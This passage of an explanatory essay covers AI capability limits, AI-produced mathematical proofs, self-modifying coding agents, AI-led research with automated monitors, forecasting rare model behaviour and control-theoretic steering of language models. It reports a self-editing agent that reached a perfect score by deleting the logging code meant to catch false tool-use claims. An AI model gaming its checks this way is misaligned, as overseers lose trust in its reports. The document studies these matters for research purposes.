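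These results are compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found. If the training problems reward only what the model already does fairly often, training may mostly make the model do those things more reliably. If the problems require combinations, and the model produces the parts often enough to earn some rewards, training can produce abilities that were extremely rare before. But the invented functions are very different from real mathematics, and the experiment does not show how often this happens when developers train large models.

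As of 2026, the question remains open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that Yue and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for training that follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, which could let the model succeed often enough to learn.

### Rare or absent?

Researchers disagree partly about what it means for a base model to lack an ability. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model has some chance of producing any text that fits within its output length. *The Invisible Leash* therefore also uses a probability threshold and treats answers below it as out of reach in practice. Where researchers set the threshold affects which abilities count as new.

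Sampling can't show that an ability is absent. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, it will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts will miss the ability about 90% of the time. A training run that produced a million answers to similar questions would include about 100 successes, which could be enough for the model to start improving. The ability might then seem new to the developer, although a longer test of the base model would have found it.

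A large k creates the opposite problem, because lucky guesses can raise pass@k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A correct final number on its own is therefore weak evidence of ability, so Yue and colleagues also checked some of the written reasoning. Their programming tests were much harder to pass by luck.

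For someone assessing a model's risks, how easily training can make the ability common matters more than whether it is rare or absent in the base model. Training could still easily make it common even if the base model fails a few hundred times in a test.

### Evidence from unsolved problems

A model that solves an unsolved mathematical problem can't have memorised the proof, but researchers still have to check that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that the mathematician who runs the list of problems had missed.

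That mathematician, Thomas Bloom, later selected 68 difficult and significant Erdős problems for a benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. All were unsolved in August 2026, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the benchmark in September. A model has up to 72 hours and $300 per problem to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Of the five models Epoch AI tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

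Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model. Astra solved five problems across all attempts. The last column below shows the range of success rates that fit each result, using a 95% interval. This calculation treats every attempt as alike, which is a simplification.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
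| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Any problem with five failures | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

Most of the unsolved problems had between two and five attempts, so Epoch's results are weak evidence about which of them were beyond the model. The exercise cost more than $220,000 in total, so measuring pass@256 on problems like these would be expensive.

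By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

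Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI withdrew three the day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two papers that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

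A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but not that the statement matches the problem people care about or that the accompanying paper gives the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. They found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Epoch reduces this risk in its benchmark by fixing the formal statement beforehand and checking that each submission proves exactly that statement.

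In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Lean proof on 10 November. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it is over what the model proved.

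The proof also built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He believes that the other half of the problem, determining whether the theory has a "mass gap", has no such starting point, and he guesses that a solution is far off. This would fit a system that is very good at combining and extending known methods, but one physicist's guess is weak evidence for a limit.

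The verified proofs show that a network can produce answers that weren't in its training data. They don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because nobody has published a comparison with the base models behind these systems. A base model might have produced the same proofs if given an enormous number of attempts.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

A system can also improve without changing any weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a programming agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang's team tested each change instead.

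The process starts with one simple agent. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive, and a language model examines the agent's record on past tasks and proposes an improvement. The agent then edits its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a change that looks unhelpful may lead to a better one later.

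After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing between them. These improvements also helped when the team switched to a different language model, so they did more than compensate for one model's weaknesses.

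The language model's weights stayed the same, as did the program that picked agents from the archive and the tests that scored them. The gains therefore resemble those from the loops and external memory described earlier, except that the system wrote the improvements itself. Zhang's team could probably have written similar tools by hand, since programming agents with such tools already existed. The experiment shows that a system can find useful changes to its own software, but not that it can keep doing so indefinitely with the same language model.

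One experiment also showed why the fixed parts matter. The team wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, and checked for this with markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, without solving the problem. It could do this because it was allowed to edit that code.

### AI systems in AI research

At AI companies, such systems now help to build their successors, whose weights do change. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task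 under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, according to Raj, while the Reuters report in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Either way it rose very quickly, but the measurement has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself pointed to the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The company also has a commercial interest in its model appearing capable. And the figure measures who does the work, not how much that work improves the next model. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still made the few most important decisions.

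People see only a small part of this work directly. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

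### Who fixes the weights now?

The argument that a network cannot exceed its design included the premise that designers' choices fix the architecture and the weights. If "fix" means "cause", these systems don't refute the premise, because the chain of causes always leads back to a person. Silver and colleagues chose none of AlphaGo Zero's training games, but their code and some random numbers produced all of them. If Claude chooses the learning rate for its successor, it does so because people at Anthropic built Claude and gave it the task.

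However, we can learn less and less from the chain about what people selected. In ordinary training, people can at least list the hyperparameters, data and objective they chose and give a reason for each. When an AI system makes some of these choices and a supervisor looks only at the final result, no person selected that part of the list, or the weights of the system that did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control.

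Self-improvement also changes which limits apply. A network's architectural limits do not apply to a successor with a different architecture, and a system that can change its own data, objective or learning procedure may get past a training limit. The limits that remain are those that no version of the system can change, such as the available computing power, the information it can obtain and permissions enforced from outside. AlphaGo Zero could improve its play in unforeseen ways, but it could not change the rules of Go or the program that counted the score.

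## How far behaviour can be predicted

People may want to predict at least four things about a neural network: one particular output, its average loss after training, its score on a particular task, and how often it does something rare. Forecasters have had much more success with some of these than with others.

### Weak emergence

People often call a network's behaviour "emergent" and conclude that nobody can predict it. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the word an exact meaning for a system of many small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

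Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It uses a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells but grows irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it.

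Weak emergence still allows prediction. Someone with a fast computer can run the simulation ahead of the real system. People can also run many cases to find statistical laws, such as how often a random starting pattern in the Game of Life soon produces a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid.

Bedau intended weak emergence to be a fact about the system, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the system to predict its behaviour. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes an objection by Wilson and others that the concept can only concern what people know, and offers an interpretation that supports Bedau.

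For prediction, the bigger problem is proving that a feature is weakly emergent, which requires ruling out every possible shortcut. Bedau admits he knows of no such proof for the R pentomino and relies on the evidence that nobody has found a shortcut. A stronger result holds for the Game of Life as a whole. It can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether the pattern will ever settle down. Particular patterns can still be easy to predict. For example, anyone can work out where an undisturbed glider will be after a million steps.

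Schuurmans showed that a language model with unlimited external memory can run any program, so some general questions about such systems are undecidable. But one pass through a trained network takes a fixed number of steps, so nothing about its result is undecidable. Someone could also find a different calculation that gives nearly the same answer, as Kamb and Ganguli did for some image generators. Weak emergence is a reasonable guess about much of what large networks do, but nobody has proved it.

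A shortcut does not guarantee a good forecast either. The rule x → 4x(1−x) has a shortcut, but small errors in the starting value still grow as the rule is repeated.

### The same prompt, different answers

When a model samples its tokens, even someone who knows all the probabilities will often predict the wrong token. In the earlier example, "mat" had a probability of 67%, so predicting "mat" would be wrong about a third of the time. Greedy decoding should remove this uncertainty, but in practice the same prompt can still produce different answers.

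The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but their sums also depend on the order of addition.

A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores,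 this can reverse their order. The new top token then becomes part of the text, and everything after it may be different. Many engineers instead blame parallel processing, in which the order of additions can depend on which part of the chip finishes first, but running a model twice on exactly the same set of requests normally gives identical results.

Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers forced the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a partly optimised version of this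 change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processors, can significantly change a model's responses. The effect is largest in models that write out long reasoning, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different argument and sometimes a different answer.

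Engineers can therefore make a model give exactly the same reply to the same input if they let it run more slowly. This helps them reproduce and investigate a failure, but, as with Turing's program at Manchester, it doesn't tell them how the model will reply to a new input.

### Small changes early in training

Training adds another source of uncertainty, because a developer who repeats a training run may get a different network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a change can cause this. They trained a network up to a certain point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. Then they trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness held equal.

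To compare the two finished networks, they mixed the networks' weights in different proportions. If both networks have reached essentially the same solution, a mixture should work about as well as either. If the mixtures have a higher loss, there is a "barrier" between the networks, and they have probably reached different solutions.

Changing a single weight at the very start of training reliably produced a barrier, but changes of the same size had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

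Two networks can look different because the same neurons appear in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons to match as closely as they could, but the barriers did not shrink. This suggests that the networks computed different things, although a better matching method might still shrink the barriers. A wider and shallower network with a slower start to training was less sensitive, but no combination of settings they tried removed the effect.

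The name "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaos, where small errors grow exponentially. In these experiments, the distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, so the comparison with chaos is only partial. Most of the detailed results come from fairly small image networks. Networks that had already been trained once were usually far more stable when trained further, but for some language tasks, longer initial training made them less stable.

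Kwok and colleagues trained the networks long enough for both copies to perform similarly on training and test images. A developer may thus know roughly how well a network will perform without knowing which weights a training run will produce.

### Forecasting the average loss

The average loss is the most predictable of the four targets. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve called a scaling law. The most common form is

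L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data become. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the small models.

Suppose E is 1.7, each of the other two terms starts at 0.4, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.5. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much data halves both terms, and the loss falls to 2.1. Another tenfold increase in both brings it to 1.9. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each model needs about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

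OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. The company fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to accurately forecast the model's final loss on a collection of its own code.

Scaling laws can also mislead people. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who followed the 2020 recommendation trained their models too little.

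Lourie and colleagues found that careful tuning matters most when fitting such a law. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

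Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. The table shows two invented curves that agree exactly at the two smallest model sizes. For both curves, the amount of training data is assumed to grow in step with the model.

| Size relative to the smallest model | Loss if E = 1.7 and the rest halves at each step | Loss if E = 1.5 and the rest falls by 40% at each step |
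|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| No limit | 1.70 | 1.50 |

More measurements at small sizes would help tell these curves apart, but every measurement contains noise. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time using a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values of E. The estimate of E can change which design seems better. They compared two transformer designs that differed in where they placed the normalisation layers, which keep the network's numbers within a convenient range. One design was better at every size where the law was reliable. The other appeared to overtake it at much larger sizes, but only when each design was fitted with its own E.

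### Tasks and sudden improvements

A forecast of the loss leaves open what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with, say, multiplying two numbers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They pointed to tasks where models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Extending the small models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. (This meaning of "emergent" is different from Bedau's, which concerns simulation.)

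In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chances for each token multiplied together, as with the ten-step solution in the previous section.

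| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. At 50% accuracy per token, a test with 200 questions would probably show no correct answers. Someone who tracked accuracy per token could have predicted the improvement.

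This explains well why some jumps surprise people, but the jumps can still matter. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares about the last column. Forecasters also have to know in advance which underlying measure to track, and a different measure doesn't always help. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent".

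Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how often task performance follows a simple trend. For 46 tasks from an earlier study, they plotted models' scores against the models' loss on a fixed set of text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell with larger models, rose and then fell (or the reverse), varied too much to judge, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

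Some of this irregularity depends on how performance is tested. One set of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in the earlier study and a clean trend in a second one, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Another task seemed to have no trend in the second study only because the models' losses were too similar. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The 39% figure is therefore specific to one collection of models and tasks. For now, a trend on one task is weak evidence that another task will show one, though Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may make task performance easier to forecast.

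Developers can sometimes avoid the problem. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their architectures differ. A developer choosing between two architectures can therefore pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities the model will have. This doesn't work when the training data change.

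### Estimating rare behaviour

Rare failures are hard to forecast because tests include far fewer prompts than real use. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At a billion prompts a day, that rate would mean three million daily failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 99,999 times out of 100,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its probability of producing the behaviour is above zero. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

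Their method extrapolates how these highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n and many kinds of data

log n ≈ c − a × log(−log Q(n))

where a and c are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line to larger n.

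This means the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. The developer can make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

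Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of these prompts and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the whole test sample (after transforming the probabilities) instead of concentrating on its riskiest prompts. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast missed, calculated from their average errors.

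| Forecast | Typical error using the riskiest prompts | Typical error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any prompt | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 times | 300 times |

Some large misses raise the average error to 50 times, but 72% of the forecasts for the highest probability of any prompt were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

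Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful text or keyword, because that takes little compute. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their predictions of when the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though the model may behave differently in open-ended use.

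The forecasts were checked only on sets at most about a thousand times bigger than the test samples, far short of billions of prompts. They also depend heavily on ten data points. Above all, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Attackers who study a model and change their approach break this assumption, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for the model.

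Newer methods estimate the probability of rare outputs by making them more common and then correcting for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered, unsafe version of the model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered version than from the original, each occurrence is counted as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

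In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, for example, they might first find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, then search among similar prompts for the longest tenth of those, and so on. If 30% of answers reach the target length after three such stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The method needs only the model's replies, and as few as 200 of them. However, it builds its prompts from random points in another model's space of token vectors, and the estimates vary substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

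Developers may also be able to make models' behaviour easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that a fixed forecasting method estimates its highest risk scores more accurately. Even an accurate estimate is still a probability, and ruling out a behaviour for every input in a set requires a proof.

### The record up to 2026

Forecasts of overall AI progress have had mixed results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI measured a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best model would have scored about 165 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

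The same index also shows how such a forecast can fail. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Someone who extended the earlier trend would have forecast far too little progress, and could not have foreseen the change from the earlier scores.

Expert judgement has not clearly done better than extending trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. The experts answered questions about particular achievements, while the index averages over many, so this doesn't prove that extending a trend is better than asking experts. Two models with the same index score can have quite different strengths, so a developer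 with an accurate forecast of the score would still not know which new abilities to test for.

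## What it means for a network to be controllable

Calling a network controllable may mean that users can get the outputs they want, or that unwanted outputs cannot occur. A network can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant accepts three requests, numbered 1 to 3. The hotel wants guests to be able to book and cancel rooms, and the assistant never to delete the guest list. The table compares four versions of the assistant.

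| Version | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Can guests book and cancel? | Is the list safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Book | Cancel | Delete list | Yes | No |
| B | Book | Book | Book | No | Yes |
| C | Book | Cancel | Book | Yes | Yes |
| D | Book | Delete list | Delete list | No | No |

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, a system is controllable if someone can bring it from any starting state to any output in a target set. If the target set contains all three actions, only version A is controllable, because in that version a guest can delete the list. We therefore can't tell much about a system's safety from its controllability without knowing the target set.

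### Control theory without usable equations

Engineers developed control theory for machines whose equations they could write down. Suppose a room is x degrees warmer than the air outside. Each hour it loses a tenth of that difference and the heater adds u degrees, so the difference an hour later is 0.9x + u. To reach a target in one hour, the heater has to add the target minus 0.9x. The equation also shows the heater's limits. If it can add at most 2 degrees an hour, a room that starts at the outside temperature will never get 20 degrees warmer than outside, because it would then be losing heat as fast as the heater supplied it.

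A trained network is also an equation, but it has billions of terms, and nobody can solve it for the required input in this way. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that moving from explicit equations to learned systems is notably harder for control theory than its earlier move from continuous to digital systems. Researchers have tried several approaches since 2023, but the review *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field has "no unified framework".

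### Steering a model with prompts

In an early paper, *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues treat a chatbot as a system whose state is the text in its context window and whose controller is the user. They call a sentence meaningful if someone could put it together from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads to it with near certainty within a limited number of steps. They assume that well-trained chatbots have certain properties and conclude from this that such chatbots are controllable.

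Their proof requires that, with the rest of the text held fixed, changing one particular token can produce every possible next output, and that each choice of token produces a different one. This is a strong condition because, in ordinary text, changing one word often leaves the most probable next word the same. Soatto and colleagues postulate a similar one-to-one property for sentences grouped by meaning, but they don't prove that real models have it.

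They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a skilled attacker could steer a controllable chatbot anywhere. They propose that designers change the sampling step so that the model turns away before it enters a forbidden region, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles. This safeguard would deliberately make the chatbot less controllable in the formal sense.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that restricting the theory to meaningful sentences leaves out strange inputs and outputs, which limits its practical use. They instead took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model output the target when placed before the passage. The prompt could be nonsense. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have between 7 and 40 billion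 weights.

When the target was the token that came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were already most probable. When the team drew targets from the most to the least probable tokens, the rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Yet some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after the team added four tokens or fewer, so an output that is improbable under ordinary prompts may still be reachable.

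The figures of 46%, 85% and 97% are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. The experiments also covered only a single output token, so they don't show that a prompt can steer a whole conversation.

Bhargava and colleagues proved that some outputs are unreachable for a single attention layer. The layer's output is a blend of contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. In a simplified example with two numbers, the desired output lies along the first axis and the fixed text contributes (1, 2), so the prompt has to cancel the 2 along the second axis. If each prompt token can contribute a length of at most 0.5, three tokens can cancel at most 1.5, which isn't enough. This argument doesn't rule out success with four tokens. In the theorem, the maximum contribution per token depends on the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. The theorem doesn't cover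 a whole model, which has many layers in sequence.

### Reachable and controllable sets in a dialogue

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Apple, offers a statistical method that treats the model as a closed box and needs no assumptions about its internal workings.

A dialogue begins in a starting state, such as an opening message. At each turn the user supplies an input, the model replies, and a fixed rule measures the reply, for example by counting its words. The reachable set for a starting state contains every measurement that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce after a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the measurements that users can reach from every starting state.

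For example, suppose users ask for sentences of one to five words after one of three openings. After "Hello" they can get 1, 2, 3 or 5 words, after "Hi" they can get 2, 3, 4 or 5, and after "Hey" only 2, 3 or 5. The controllable set is 2, 3 and 5, because only those lengths are available after all three openings.

A single unusual starting state could leave the controllable set empty, so Cheng and colleagues allow a share α of exceptions. With α = 0.1, a measurement counts as controllable if users can reach it from at least 90% of starting states. For measurements on a continuous scale, they also accept values close to the target and divide the scale into bins. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 divides a formality score between 0 and 1 into ten bins.

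These definitions require only that a suitable input exists, not that the user knows which one it is. A model that wrote formal text when asked for informal text, and the reverse, could have a perfect controllable set and still confuse its users. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request.

### How many samples are enough

To estimate a reachable set, a program draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution, runs the dialogue with each, and records which bins the replies fall into. The tester has to decide how rare an output may be before it stops counting. If p is that threshold, N is the number of bins and δ is the accepted risk of missing something, the number of samples m must satisfy

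m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The proof starts with one bin of probability at least p. A single sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term of the formula. The first term is needed because m samples can fill at most m bins.

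For N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.99), or about 527.2, so 528 samples suffice. The number required grows slowly with N but quickly as p shrinks. Lowering p to 0.001 raises the number required to 5,296.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights. With p = 0.05, the formula requires 104 samples. The guarantee held over 200 repetitions, and about 40 samples would have been enough. However, an example in the paper's appendix, about toxic language, appears to mix two kinds of logarithm. For N = 8, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, it gives 2,204 samples, but the formula requires 5,073. With only 2,204, the upper bound on the risk of missing a bin is about 88% instead of 5%.

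A second formula gives the number of starting states, k, needed to estimate the controllable set:

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted risk for this step, and ε limits the error that wrongly included outputs may leave in the estimate. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the result is 56.9, so the tester needs 57 starting states. An output that users can reach from fewer than 90% of starting states would have a chance below 0.9^57, or about 0.25%, of passing 57 independent checks.

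Combining the two results requires all 57 reachable sets to be right. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the probability that all 57 are right is only about 5%, so taking 528 samples at each of 57 starting states guarantees almost nothing about the controllable set. The tester has to make each reachable set much more reliable. Using 64 starting states and 1,008 samples at each raises the overall confidence to 95% and takes about 64,500 dialogues. The team's software automatically searches for the combination that needs the fewest dialogues.

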